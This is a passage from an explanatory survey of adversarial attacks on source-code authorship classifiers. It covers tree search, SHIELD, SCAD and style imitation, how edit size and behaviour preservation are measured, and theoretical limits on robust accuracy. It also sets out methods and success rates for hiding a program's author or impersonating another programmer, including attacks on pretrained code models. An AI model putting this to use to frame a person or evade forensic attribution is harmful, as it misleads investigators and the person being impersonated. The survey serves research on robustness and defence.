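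After a fixed number of rounds, the attack commits to the edit that leads from the root to the child with the highest average. In this example that is the loop edit, so the while-loop version becomes the new root and the search continues from there. The search ends when the classifier names Bob, the attack reaches its limit, or several moves in a row bring no improvement.

The attack never measured the score of the while-loop version on its own. If that score were still 0.05, hill climbing would have rejected the loop change because it brought no immediate improvement. Tree search can favor the change because later edits that build on it improve the score.

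### Results with 204 programmers

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on their set of 204 authors and eight problems, always using a test problem that had been left out of training. They formatted every file with the same tool and expanded the macros, which are abbreviations that contestants define to write code faster. In a side experiment, a classifier that used only layout features identified 27.5% of programmers from unformatted code but 4.5% after formatting.

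They attacked their own versions of two classifiers: the random forest that Simko and colleagues used, without its layout features, and DL-CAIS, which they describe as an LSTM.

| Measure | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Untargeted success | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Targeted success, with two files by the victim | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Targeted success, without the victim's code | 71.2% | 69.1% |

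The untargeted rates are percentages of the files that the classifier had attributed correctly before the attack, so accuracy under attack falls below 1% for both classifiers. For the targeted attacks, the researchers picked 20 of the 204 programmers at random and had each one imitate the other 19 on all eight problems, for a total of 3,040 attempts per classifier.

The LSTM is easier to mislead than the random forest when the attacker has the victim's files, but harder when the attacker doesn't. Quiring and colleagues explain that the LSTM relies more on declared names and included libraries, which are hard to guess but easy to copy. Template transformers accounted for 48.04% of the edits in impersonations against the LSTM and 38.42% against the random forest.

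In one successful impersonation, the attack introduced a new name for the type `double`, turned the outer for loop into a while loop, moved a declaration out of the inner for loop and replaced `cout` with `printf`. The victim favors while loops and `printf`. The classifier named the victim even though the edited program kept much of the original author's code, including an unusual loop counter called `ccr`.

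Most of the 20 programmers could be impersonated by nearly all the others. Two had low impersonation rates against the random forest, although 68% and 79% of the other programmers impersonated them on at least one problem.

### Why a few lines change so many features

The files averaged 74 lines. Most successful hiding attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, and most impersonations affected no more than ten. Yet most hiding attacks on the random forest altered about half of its features.

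Quiring and colleagues attribute this largely to TF-IDF weighting, which DL-CAIS also uses. They don't spell out the arithmetic, but the effect arises if term frequency means a term's share of all the terms in the file. Suppose `ans` makes up 6 of 200 terms, a share of 0.030. If an edit elsewhere adds 10 terms, the share falls to 6/210, or about 0.029. The share of every other term that the edit didn't touch falls too. Only terms that don't occur in the file keep the same weight, which is zero.

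The data fit this explanation. On average, 53.12% of the random forest's features were non-zero for an author, close to the share that the attacks changed. For the LSTM, the average was 12.11%, and the attacks changed fewer of its features.

The count includes every feature that changed even slightly, so it doesn't mean that half of a programmer's style had disappeared. A decision tree compares a feature with a threshold, so a tiny shift matters only if it crosses that threshold. Some hiding attacks succeeded by changing only a few features, for instance by including another library.

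### Can people spot the edits?

Quiring and colleagues asked 15 people to pick out edited programs: four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists. Each participant received nine solutions to the same problem, each by a different author. Three were unmodified examples for reference. Participants had to sort the other six into original and modified, knowing that three had been modified.

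Participants trying to detect tampering were right 60.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The undergraduates did best, at 66.7%, and the professionals scored 60.0%. Several people mistook unused type names or inconsistent use of operators in genuine files for signs of tampering.

The study collected only 90 judgements, too few to distinguish a weak ability to spot the edits from luck. Participants also judged whether code looked modified, not whether it looked like the victim's. An investigator who has the victim's other programs might do better, as the forewarned participants did in the study by Simko and colleagues, though they were judging forgeries made by hand.

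### Attacks with different access

The tree search needs a score for every candidate author after each query, and a real attribution service might not reveal that much. Later attacks make different demands:

- **SHIELD**, by Abuhamad, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *SHIELD*, also uses scores, but it inserts new code and leaves the existing code alone.
- **SCAD**, by Liu, Ji and colleagues, in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers*, needs only the predicted author, because the attacker trains a substitute model to guide the edits.
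- **Style imitation and hiding**, by Li and colleagues, needs no queries at all, only samples of other people's code.

| Attack | Output the attacker sees | Code samples needed | Programmers | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | All scores | None, or two files by the victim | 204 | 99% | 69% to 81% |
| SHIELD | All scores | None, or two files by the victim | 200 (100 for targeted) | 99% | 67% to 82% |
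| SCAD | Predicted author | Files by at least some of the candidates | 1,600 | Over 60% | Over 30% |
| Style imitation and hiding | None | Files by the victim, or by every candidate when hiding | 204 | 95% | 37% to 44% |

These figures are all for C++ contest code, but they are not strictly comparable because the classifiers and denominators differ. For untargeted attacks, the figures for tree search and style hiding cover only files that the classifier originally attributed correctly, while SHIELD's figure covers all test files, including the 5% to 16% that were already misattributed.

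#### SHIELD: inserting code

SHIELD adds variable declarations, loops whose condition is never true and functions that nothing calls. In the summing program, an insertion might look like this:

```cpp
    int flagcount = 10000;
    while (flagcount < 0)
        printf("%d\n", flagcount);
```

SHIELD inserts a loop that never runs, but the loop's words and structure still enter the classifier's features. In the untargeted attack, SHIELD starts with two lines of random content and queries the classifier up to 20 times. If that fails, it adds two more lines and tries again, up to 20 lines. If the attacker has two files by the victim, SHIELD builds the insertions from the names and statements most typical of those files. SHIELD worked against all six attribution methods that Abuhamad and colleagues tried, including the random forest, DL-CAIS and four convolutional networks.

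They also compared SHIELD with the tree search, using 20 programmers and allowing 20 queries. Both hid the author more than 97% of the time. SHIELD was better at imitation when the attacker lacked the victim's code, and the tree search was better when the attacker had it.

Quiring and colleagues had ruled out junk code because it looks suspicious, and an investigator could also delete code that never runs. To make the insertions harder to find, SHIELD can pass the file through an obfuscator, a tool that makes code cryptic without changing what it does. Imitation still succeeded more than half the time against classifiers trained on obfuscated code. But an obfuscated file would hardly look like the victim's normal code, so this version seems better suited to hiding an author's identity than to framing someone.

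The detailed results warrant some caution because, for each of ten programmers, the 2023 version reports exactly the same success rate under three different classifiers, which is probably a mistake. The journal version, *SHIELD* (2025), gives the same headline figures.

#### SCAD: training a substitute

Quiring and colleagues had already tried a substitute model in a small test against the random forest. They trained it on separate files by the same programmers and attacked it instead of the original. Of the programs that misled the substitute, 79% also misled the original, and the overall success rate was 52%.

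SCAD builds on this idea. Its substitute is a neural network that counts paths in the syntax tree, each leading from a token up to another token or to the root. The attacker can compute gradients on this network, which is not possible with the real classifier, and uses them to choose among 37 rewriting rules. Let *x*ᵢ be the number of times path *i* occurs, *F*ₜ the substitute's score for the target author and *F*ⱼ its score for author *j*. If an edit makes path *i* more frequent, the path contributes

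∂*F*ₜ/∂*x*ᵢ × |Σ ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ|

where the sum runs over all authors except the target. The contribution is zero unless more of this path would raise the target's score and lower the combined score of everyone else. For a path that the edit makes rarer, the signs are reversed.

Suppose turning the for loop into a while loop adds a path with derivatives 0.4 for the target and −0.3 for the others, and removes a path with derivatives −0.2 and 0.1. The edit then scores 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14. If renaming `sum` scores 0.05, SCAD changes the loop because that edit scores higher. It keeps choosing edits this way until the substitute classifier predicts the target, then tests the edited code on the real classifier.

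The choice of edits strongly affected how often the classifier named the wrong programmer. In a test on 100 programs, it did so 12.64% of the time when SCAD's rules were applied at random and 22.46% of the time when all of them were applied.

Both attacks succeed less often when the attacker cannot see the classifier's scores. When Liu and colleagues gave attackers the random forest's scores on the 204-author set, the tree search hid the author in 88.79% of cases and SCAD in 90.13%. When the attackers knew the classifier's design but could not see its scores, the rates fell to 70.75% and 69.06%. On a larger set of 1,600 programmers, SCAD did better than the tree search in both settings, but both attacks succeeded less often than on the small set. The lower rates on the larger set are a little surprising, since the classifier could name more wrong authors, and Simko and colleagues had found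 hiding easier with more authors.

Liu and colleagues also let the classifier output "unknown" when its confidence was low. They found it easier to make code by someone outside the classifier's list of programmers look like the work of someone on the list than the reverse.

#### Imitating a style without queries

The imitation attack by Li and colleagues compares a program with the victim's files, using their catalogue of 23 style attributes. It averages the victim's values for numerical attributes, such as nesting depth, and ranks the victim's choices by frequency for others, such as loop type. It then changes every attribute of the program that differs from the victim's habits.

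If Bob's files used while loops, printed with `cout` and called their results `ans`, the attack would change Alice's summing program to match on all three. It chooses these changes without using the classifier.

To hide an author, the attack makes the same comparison with every other candidate and imitates the one whose style would require changing the most lines. The reasoning is that more changes leave less of the original style in the code.

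Li and colleagues tested both attacks on DL-CAIS and PbNN, the path-based network, with contest code and with code from GitHub.

| Dataset | Authors | Imitation, DL-CAIS | Imitation, PbNN | Hiding, DL-CAIS | Hiding, PbNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCJ, C++ | 204 | 43.9% | 36.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| GCJ, Java | 74 | 17.7% | 21.0% | 66.3% | 60.3% |
| GitHub, C | 67 | 24.3% | 18.4% | 75.0% | 42.7% |
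| GitHub, Java | 40 | 45.1% | 74.6% | 45.0% | 64.5% |

Hiding worked much better on the C++ contest code than on the other datasets. The C++ dataset has only eight files per author, while the others have 30 or more, so the classifiers had less to learn from. The language may matter too, because only 13 of the 23 attributes apply to Java.

On the GitHub Java code, imitation misled PbNN more often than hiding did, even though every successful imitation also hides the author. The two attacks make different edits, and their success rates have different denominators. But the result suggests that picking the candidate who requires the most changes is not always the best way to hide.

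On the C++ contest code, even replacing each attribute's value at random made DL-CAIS misidentify the author 77.9% of the time and PbNN 84.0% of the time. These rates are far higher than those Liu and colleagues found for random edits, but the two studies used different rules and data.

The main advantage of skipping the queries is speed. Li and colleagues' attack took an average of 1.5 seconds per program to imitate a style, while the tree search took 2,417 seconds (about 40 minutes) against DL-CAIS on the same dataset. In their tests, the tree search also succeeded less often, with a 22.2% imitation rate against DL-CAIS, but they limited it to three edits per program and did not limit their own attack this way.

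More recent studies have tested these edits on newer classifiers. Dipongkor and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite programs using rules from earlier attacks. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) examined whether general-purpose language models could still recognise an author after edits made by the tree search or Li and colleagues' method.

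## How small are the successful edits, and does the program still behave the same?

When Quiring and colleagues disguised a program's author, they usually changed fewer than five lines but often altered about half of the random forest's features. Whether such an edit is small depends on the measure, and researchers use at least four: the number of transformations, the number of lines changed, the distance the program moves in the model's feature space, and whether a reader notices.

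### Four measures that disagree

The table applies these measures to single edits of the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The last column is a guess.

| Edit | Transformations | Lines changed | Change in the model's input | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `sum` to `ans` | 1 | 3 | Three tokens | Probably not |
| Rename `sum` to `b5saeqw1` | 1 | 3 | Three tokens | Yes |
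| Indent with tabs instead of spaces | 1 | 7 | None, if the model ignores layout | Probably not |
| Add `if (false);` inside the loop | 1 | 1 | Five tokens and a new branch in the tree | Yes |

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the name `b5saeqw1` to show that a very small change can look unnatural. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) points out that code has no equivalent of the imperceptible changes possible in images. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the edit, so the practical question is whether the edited version looks odd on its own.

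Distance in feature space depends on how the model represents code and how researchers measure it. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* compares the directions of the vectors that a pretrained model produces for the original and edited code, scoring identical directions as 100%. In clone detection, the average similarity was 98.36% for BeamAttack, which only renames identifiers, 96.80% for Strike and 94.05% for CODA. These edits look very small by that measure, but even a five-line edit can look very large when researchers count the features it changes.

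Programmers rate the variable names chosen by some attacks as much more natural than those chosen by others. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced ALERT, asked four programmers to rate the new variable names in 100 short C snippets from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT's names averaged close to 4. MHM, which picks names at random, averaged 1.86 in developers' ratings cited by Le-Cong and colleagues.

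*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* compared five attacks and found that the more successful ones often produced less natural code. Strike is a partial exception because it succeeded more often than the four attacks its developers compared it with, yet twelve evaluators rated its edits highly for naturalness.

Le-Cong and colleagues had ten developers judge more than a thousand edits of 18 kinds, all meant to preserve behaviour. The developers considered 58.8% of them natural and 19.3% unnatural. In tests of program repair models, natural edits accounted for only 52.4% of the inputs on which the models were fragile. Results that include unnatural edits may therefore exaggerate how often ordinary variation in code causes errors, though an attacker may not care how the code looks. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, since three of the four senior developers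 interviewed beforehand were unsure what "natural" meant.

### How many transformations an attack needs

Li and colleagues measured how an attack's success depends on the number of edits. They ran Quiring and colleagues' tree search against DL-CAIS on the C++ contest programs of 20 randomly chosen authors, and capped the number of transformations per program.

| Transformations allowed | Hiding the author | Imitating a chosen author |
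|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 38.8% |

As before, only the hiding rates exclude programs that DL-CAIS had already misattributed, but the exclusion explains little of the gap. If the rate were calculated over all test programs, hiding with one edit would still succeed about 40% of the time.

Raising the cap from three to five increased the success rate of hiding by less than 3 percentage points, but increased that of imitation by more than 16.

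Hiding needs fewer edits because any wrong author will do. Let *g*ⱼ(*x′*) be the classifier's score for author *j* on the edited program *x′*. If Alice wrote the program, hiding her requires

*g*(Alice) < the highest score among the other authors

while imitating Bob requires

*g*(Bob) > the highest score among all authors except Bob.

Suppose one edit changes the scores as follows (the numbers are invented).

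| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Everyone else combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The edit has doubled Bob's score, but the classifier now attributes the program to Carol. This hides Alice, the real author, but to imitate Bob, the edit would have to raise his score above both Alice's and Carol's. Quiring and colleagues could sometimes hide an author from the random forest by changing only a few features, but imitation generally required changing more.

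A cap on the number of transformations does not guarantee that the edited program still works.

### Why nobody can check every pair of programs

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Suppose one program prints 10, and another runs some program P, discards its output and then prints 10. The two are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A tool that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) derives the undecidability of equivalence from Rice's theorem, a more general result about what algorithms can determine about a program's behaviour.

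Equivalence can still be easy to settle for particular pairs of programs. One input that makes two programs produce different outputs proves that they are not equivalent, and many equivalent pairs have proofs of equivalence. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tests language models on writing such proofs step by step, in a format that separate software can check. Its benchmark has 100 equivalent pairs for each programming language.

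Attack studies usually rely on weaker evidence than a proof that the program behaves the same. Li and colleagues say they do not know how to prove their transformations sound. Quiring and colleagues cite undecidability as their reason for trying to make each transformation safe by design.

### What the usual checks can miss

A carefully designed rule can still fail in unusual cases. One of the transformations by Quiring and colleagues replaces a C++ string, which grows as needed, with an array of fixed size:

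```cpp
// Original
string s;
cin >> s;

// Edited
char s[1000];
cin >> s;
```

The array has room for 999 characters and an end marker. With a longer input, the edited program may write past the end of the array or, under the C++ rules introduced in 2020, stop reading after 999 characters. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions are not strictly equivalent. If a contest guarantees that every input fits in the array, both versions give the same output, but in a program that has to accept text of any length, the edit can introduce a serious bug.

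Compiling the edited program would not reveal this problem. A compiler catches undeclared names and many type errors, but it accepts programs that do the wrong thing, such as one whose loop never ends because two variables now share a name.

Tests compare actual behaviour, but only on the chosen inputs. Quiring and colleagues ran every edited program on the contest's test file and always got the original output. This is good evidence for those inputs, but a program with too small an array would still pass if the file contained only short strings.

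Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify Python programs or make them faster, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original on at least one input. The tests supplied with the dataset missed 202 of these 933 faulty rewrites (about 22%).

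More tests did not seem to help catch faulty rewrites. One dataset had about 21 tests per problem and another had three, but about the same share of faulty rewrites passed in both. The language models were free to rewrite the code in any way, so their error rates do not apply to fixed rules such as renaming. The weakness of the tests still matters because attack studies often rely on similar ones.

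Large test suites give stronger evidence that edits preserve behaviour. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) checks 14 kinds of edit on three Python projects with nearly 43,000 tests in total. The researchers applied one kind of edit at a time, everywhere it fitted, and no test result changed. They caution that this is not proof, since the tests may not cover all of the code's behaviour.

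Some studies compare the code itself instead of running it. Dipongkor and colleagues parsed GPT-4's rewrites and checked, for example, that the comments were gone when it had been told to remove them. This check can confirm that GPT-4 made the requested edit, but not that it left the rest of the code unchanged.

### Reusing published transformations

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried to reuse edits that earlier studies had described as preserving behaviour. They found 28 publications with 94 different transformations and took 39 from four code repositories, including those of Quiring and colleagues and Li and colleagues. They applied each one to C and C++ functions from open-source projects and read up to 20 of the results.

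Of the 39 transformations, 23 changed what the code did in at least one case. One faulty edit moved a variable's declaration into a loop. In a program that computes both a sum and a product, it would do this:

```cpp
// Before
int i;
for (i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    sum += i;
for (i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    product *= i;

// After
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    sum += i;
for (i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    product *= i;
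```

In the edited version, the first loop's `i` no longer exists when the second loop starts, so the program normally fails to compile. If the file has a global variable called `i`, the code compiles but the second loop changes that variable instead, which could affect other parts of the program.

The 23 transformations, out of 39, that Hort and colleagues rejected were not necessarily faulty in the original experiments. Some were written for whole contest files, but Hort and colleagues applied them to isolated functions, some of which contained assembly code that a renaming tool did not expect. They also rejected a transformation after finding a single error, so the figure doesn't measure how often each one fails. Still, the result means that researchers who borrow a transformation need to check it again on their own data. The 16 that passed may have faults too, since nobody read more than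 a small sample of their output.

### How Strike checks its edits

Strike needs especially careful checking because a language model writes its structural edits. The model can insert code that has no effect, replace one control structure with another, and reorder independent statements. Fixed software then renames identifiers. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* describes separate automatic checks for each kind of edit. After reordering, for example, all the original statements must still be present, and any statement that uses a variable must still come after the one that sets it.

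| Kind of edit | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting code without effect | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Replacing control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming identifiers | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Only programs that passed all the relevant checks counted as successful attacks. Replacing control structures was the hardest edit to verify.

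The researchers also ran edited code from Juliet, a collection of C programs with and without known security flaws. They put each edited function back into its original file, then compiled and ran both the original and edited versions. A program without a known flaw passed if it finished normally with the same output, and a flawed one passed if it failed in the same general way as before, which is a looser requirement than identical behaviour. About 98.6% of the edited programs passed.

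| Model | Raw success rate | Success rate with behaviour confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 97.83% | 96.35% |

Both rates cover programs that the model originally classified correctly and that the researchers could compile and run reliably. About 12% of the eligible programs could not be compiled and run reliably, and their edits may have been faulty more often. The models classified only 64% to 65% of the unedited test programs correctly, so they may have been easy to mislead.

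The researchers could not run the code for clone detection and code summarisation, because most datasets contain isolated fragments. For these tasks, they rely on the automatic checks, similarity scores and human ratings, and they do not claim that the edited code is equivalent to the original.

### How invalid programs inflate a success rate

Suppose a classifier is right about 100 programs, and an attack changes its answer on 80 of them. Tests then show that 20 of those 80 edited programs no longer behave like the originals.

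- Counting every changed answer gives a success rate of 80/100 = 80%.
- Counting only valid programs gives 60/100 = 60%.
- Removing the 20 invalid programs from the denominator as well gives 60/80 = 75%, which is still too high, because the attack tried those programs and failed to produce a valid example.

The attack might do better than 60% if it rejected invalid programs during the search and kept looking. The effect of correcting for invalid programs varies widely. The correction lowered Strike's success rate on Juliet by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, but the success rate of the word-swapping attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on OJ fell from 92.5% to 10.3%.

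In functionality classification, an invalid edit can make the classifier's new label correct. If a faulty edit turned the summing program into one that computes a factorial, a classifier that labeled it "factorial" would be right, but a careless researcher would record an error. In authorship attribution, the correct label stays the same, but a program that no longer works is of little use to someone who wants to publish it anonymously or pass it off as another person's work.

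## Why is authorship a sensitive target for style edits?

A programming task specifies what a solution must do but leaves the programmer many choices about how to write it. The attacks described so far all change a program's names, statements or structure while keeping its behaviour. Functionality depends only on behaviour, but most of the evidence for authorship is in the parts an attacker may change.

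The argument runs as follows:

1. Programs that behave the same solve the same task, so they have the same functionality label.
2. An edit that preserves behaviour therefore cannot change the correct functionality label.
3. Coding style is what still varies between programmers when their programs behave the same.
4. An edit that preserves behaviour can change the style, and with it the evidence for authorship.
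5. With enough such edits, an attacker could turn Alice's solution into exactly the text that Bob wrote for the same task. A classifier that attributes Bob's program correctly would then have to misattribute Alice's, because both inputs would be identical.

Functionality classification has no counterpart to step 5, since no behaviour-preserving edit can turn a program that computes a sum into one that computes a factorial. In principle, a functionality classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust. For a fixed list of exercises, a crude classifier could run the program on each exercise's test cases, and renaming a variable would not change its output.

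Step 3 fits the GCJ set especially well because its 204 authors all solved the same problems, so what a program does doesn't help identify who wrote it. In ordinary software, behaviour can also be a clue. If only one candidate has ever written a video decoder, a new video decoder is probably theirs, and rewriting its loops won't remove that clue. The argument is therefore strongest for contest code, which most of the experiments use.

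### The relational adversary

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) show how to make this argument exact in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. They define an attacker by a relation *R*, a set of pairs of programs (*x*, *z*) such that one allowed edit turns *x* into *z*. This relational adversary can make any number of edits in a row, with no limit on how much the program changes overall. In one of their examples, the attacker replaces a for loop with a while loop, then `printf` with `cout`, then 0 and 1 with `false` and `true`.

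The allowed edits divide all possible programs into groups. Two programs belong to the same group if a chain of edits connects them, regardless of the direction of each edit. A classifier is robust on a group exactly when it gives every program in the group the same label. If it gave two of them different labels, at least one edit in the chain between them would connect programs with different labels, so that single edit would change the classifier's answer.

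The best strategy for a fully robust classifier is to give each group the label that is most often correct there. Its accuracy is then

Σ_*C* max_*l* Σ_{*x* in *C*} μ(*x*) η(*x*, *l*)

where *C* runs over the groups, μ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly drawn program is *x*, and η(*x*, *l*) is the probability that *l* is the correct label for *x*. (The paper defines η as the probability that the label is *not* *l*, which must be a misprint, because the formula would then add up errors.) For authorship, η can be a fraction, since two people may write exactly the same short program.

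This accuracy is an upper limit set by the programs and the allowed edits, so a larger model or more training data cannot raise it. In *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (2022), a later version of the work, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues distinguish two reasons why robustness can reduce accuracy. The loss is distributional, and no classifier can avoid it, if the attacker can turn an input into one with a different best label. It is algorithmic if it comes from the classifier, for example because the model is too simple or had too few training examples. When a behaviour-preserving edit misleads a functionality classifier, the cause is algorithmic, but for an authorship classifier it may be either.

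### Two tasks and two authors

Suppose Alice and Bob have each written one program that adds the numbers from 1 to n and one that computes a factorial. All four programs are different, and each has a probability of 1/4.

If the allowed edits can turn any solution to a task into any other solution to that task, the four programs fall into two groups. The sum group contains Alice's and Bob's sum programs, and the factorial group contains the other two.

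- **Functionality:** Every program in the sum group has the label "sum", with a total probability of 1/2. The factorial group also contributes 1/2, so the ceiling is 100%.
- **Authorship:** In each group, Alice and Bob have a probability of 1/4 each. Whichever name the classifier chooses, the group contributes 1/4, so the ceiling is 50%, the same as guessing.

Suppose the attacker can now rename variables and swap one kind of loop for another, but cannot replace a loop with a formula. If Alice computes the sum with a loop and Bob uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, their sum programs are in separate groups and contribute 1/4 each. Their factorial programs both use loops, so they remain linked and contribute 1/4 together. The ceiling for authorship rises to 75%.

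| What the edits can link | Number of groups | Functionality ceiling | Authorship ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions to each task | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Only the two factorial programs | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| No two of the four programs | 4 | 100% | 100% |

With 204 equally likely authors and one solution per author for each problem, the ceiling on authorship accuracy is 1/204, or about 0.5%, if the edits link all solutions to each problem. If the edits leave the solutions to each problem in *k* separate groups, the ceiling is *k*/204. Twenty groups would give a ceiling of about 10%. A ceiling of 90% would take at least 184 groups, so most authors' solutions could not be linked by edits to anyone else's.

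If some authors are more common than others, the accuracy ceiling is higher, because a classifier can always name the most common one. If Alice wrote 90% of the files, a classifier that always answered "Alice" would be right 90% of the time and no edit could change its answer, but it couldn't tell one author from another.

### Adding edits and limiting their number

Allowing another edit can never raise the ceiling. The new edit either leaves the groups as they were or joins two of them, in which case the classifier must use one label where it could previously use two. The ceiling stays the same if both groups have the same most likely label, and falls otherwise. Joining two solutions to the same task therefore never lowers the ceiling for functionality, but it lowers the ceiling for authorship whenever the groups had different most likely authors.

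The formula assumes a classifier that never changes its answer within a group. Wang and colleagues prove that no other classifier has a higher robust accuracy when the attacker can undo every edit. Replacing for loops with while loops can be undone, but some edits in the attack by Quiring and colleagues cannot. One changes `int` to a larger number type, and changing it back might leave too little room for some values.

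When edits work in only one direction, a classifier can achieve higher robust accuracy by giving up on part of a group. Wang and colleagues describe a rare program, with a probability of 2%, that an attacker can turn into either of two common ones, with probabilities of 49% each. Neither common program can be turned into anything else. If all three have different correct labels, a classifier that gives all three the same answer is right at most 49% of the time, while one that labels both common programs correctly and ignores the rare one has a robust accuracy of 98%.

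A limit on the number of edits also helps the classifier. Suppose turning Alice's program into Bob's takes at least seven reversible edits, and an attacker can make at most three. No version is within three edits of both programs, so a classifier could attribute every version within three edits of Alice's program to Alice, and every version within three edits of Bob's to Bob. This works only if nobody else naturally writes one of the versions in between. Li and colleagues capped their tree search at three edits to preserve the original author's main style.

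### How far real edits go

Real attackers have a limited set of edits. Quiring and colleagues' transformers make 42 edits, counting each option separately, and Wang and colleagues examined 35 of them. If those 35 edits could turn any author's solution to a problem into any other author's, a classifier trained on versions with these differences removed would do no better than chance, about 0.5%. Two such classifiers identified 76.1% and 78.7% of the authors, so a lot of evidence of authorship must remain after these edits.

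But Wang and colleagues left renaming variables and functions out of the 35 edits, partly because an attacker might know the victim's naming habits better than the defender does. They also omitted an edit that moves a function's code into the places that call it, since this is hard to do safely in a large project. The two accuracy figures therefore don't measure how much evidence of authorship would remain if an attacker could also choose every name.

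Some coding habits are hard to change with fixed rules. None of Quiring and colleagues' transformers could turn Alice's loop into Bob's formula, because that requires knowing that both compute the same sum. People don't seem eager to make such changes either, since very few of the forgers in the study by Simko and colleagues changed the algorithm. Li and colleagues excluded from their list of 23 style attributes any that software couldn't change without altering the program's behaviour. They reasoned that an imitator would not use those attributes, but a classifier could still use them as evidence.

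Quiring and colleagues recommend looking for patterns that are hard to manipulate because they are complex or closely tied to what the program does. But such patterns may not always distinguish programmers well. If a contest problem has one good algorithm, most contestants will use it, so that choice will be of little help in telling them apart.

Removing every trace of an author is also difficult in practice. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) tested code standardisation, style imitation and obfuscation, and concluded that anonymising source code remains "a hard and open problem". An attacker who misleads one classifier may leave clues that another could use. The ceiling of 1/204 applies to an attacker who can make every possible edit, and no published set of rules comes close to covering them all.

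### Who is the author after the edits?

Editing a program does not change who wrote the original, but it may remove the evidence of who did. When a classifier names the wrong person, it may have missed evidence that is still in the code, or there may be none left.

The disguised program in Quiring and colleagues' example kept an unusual loop counter called `ccr`. If only the original author uses that name, the file still contains a good clue to who wrote it, and the wrong attribution is a model error.

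Now suppose the clue is gone. Alice and Bob have each written 100 programs, and their styles differ only in the choice of loop.

| | Programs with for loops | Programs with while loops |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, originally | 90 | 10 |
| Bob | 10 | 90 |
| Alice, after disguising 60 programs | 30 | 70 |

Before the edits, the best rule is to answer "Alice" for a for loop and "Bob" for a while loop, which is right for 180 of the 200 programs, or 90%. Alice then converts 60 of her for loops to while loops. This rule is still the best, because 90 of the 160 programs with while loops are Bob's, but it is now right for only 120 programs, or 60%. A classifier that uses it gets all 60 disguised programs wrong, even though "Bob" is the most probable answer given the text.

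Much of the failure in the experiments seems to be model error. When the tree search used only the 35 edits that Wang and colleagues examined, accuracy fell to 13.2% for the ordinary random forest and 21.1% for the ordinary LSTM. Yet classifiers trained without the differences those edits can make were right about three quarters of the time on unattacked programs. The ordinary classifiers had probably relied on easily changed clues even though other clues were available.

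Wang and colleagues use a malware example to illustrate how a harmless edit can change the most likely label. Suppose some zip tools look just like ransomware to a detector, so their developers agree to add a secret pattern that doesn't change what the tools do. The pattern is excellent evidence that a program is safe until ransomware developers copy it, which makes it worthless. Likewise, a coding habit identifies someone only as long as others don't imitate it.

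Wang and colleagues (2022) justify keeping the original author as the correct label by arguing that the edits change generic features and not an author's fundamental signature. That argument is reasonable for a new loop or a different print command, but harder to defend as the edits accumulate. The 2020 version gives another reason for leaving out renaming, which is that it can "significantly obscure the ground truth".

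Copying makes the label even less clear. Most of the forgers in the study by Simko and colleagues copied whole lines from the victim's programs. A classifier that then attributed the file to the victim was wrong about who had written the original program, but the victim had written some of the lines in the file.

A classifier trained to ignore style edits may also miss real differences between authors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make a model more likely to keep its answer when a small change to the input alters the correct label. Similarly, if two people wrote programs that differed only in their loops and variable names, a classifier that ignored those features would have to attribute both programs to the same person.

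### Do functionality classifiers fail just as often?

Functionality classifiers often fail about as badly as authorship classifiers. This is consistent with the argument above, which concerns how well the best possible classifier could do, because attacks test existing ones. A network that relies on the name `sushu` to recognise programs about primes is easy to mislead, but a better network need not be.

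Two 2023 studies allow a more direct comparison because each attacked the same pretrained models on both tasks. Both used a GCJ set of 660 Python files by 66 authors, with eight files per author for training and two for testing.

#### CODA

In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, authorship was clearly the easier target for CODA. The table compares the authorship results with the earlier OJ results, both given as shares of the programs that the model originally classified correctly.

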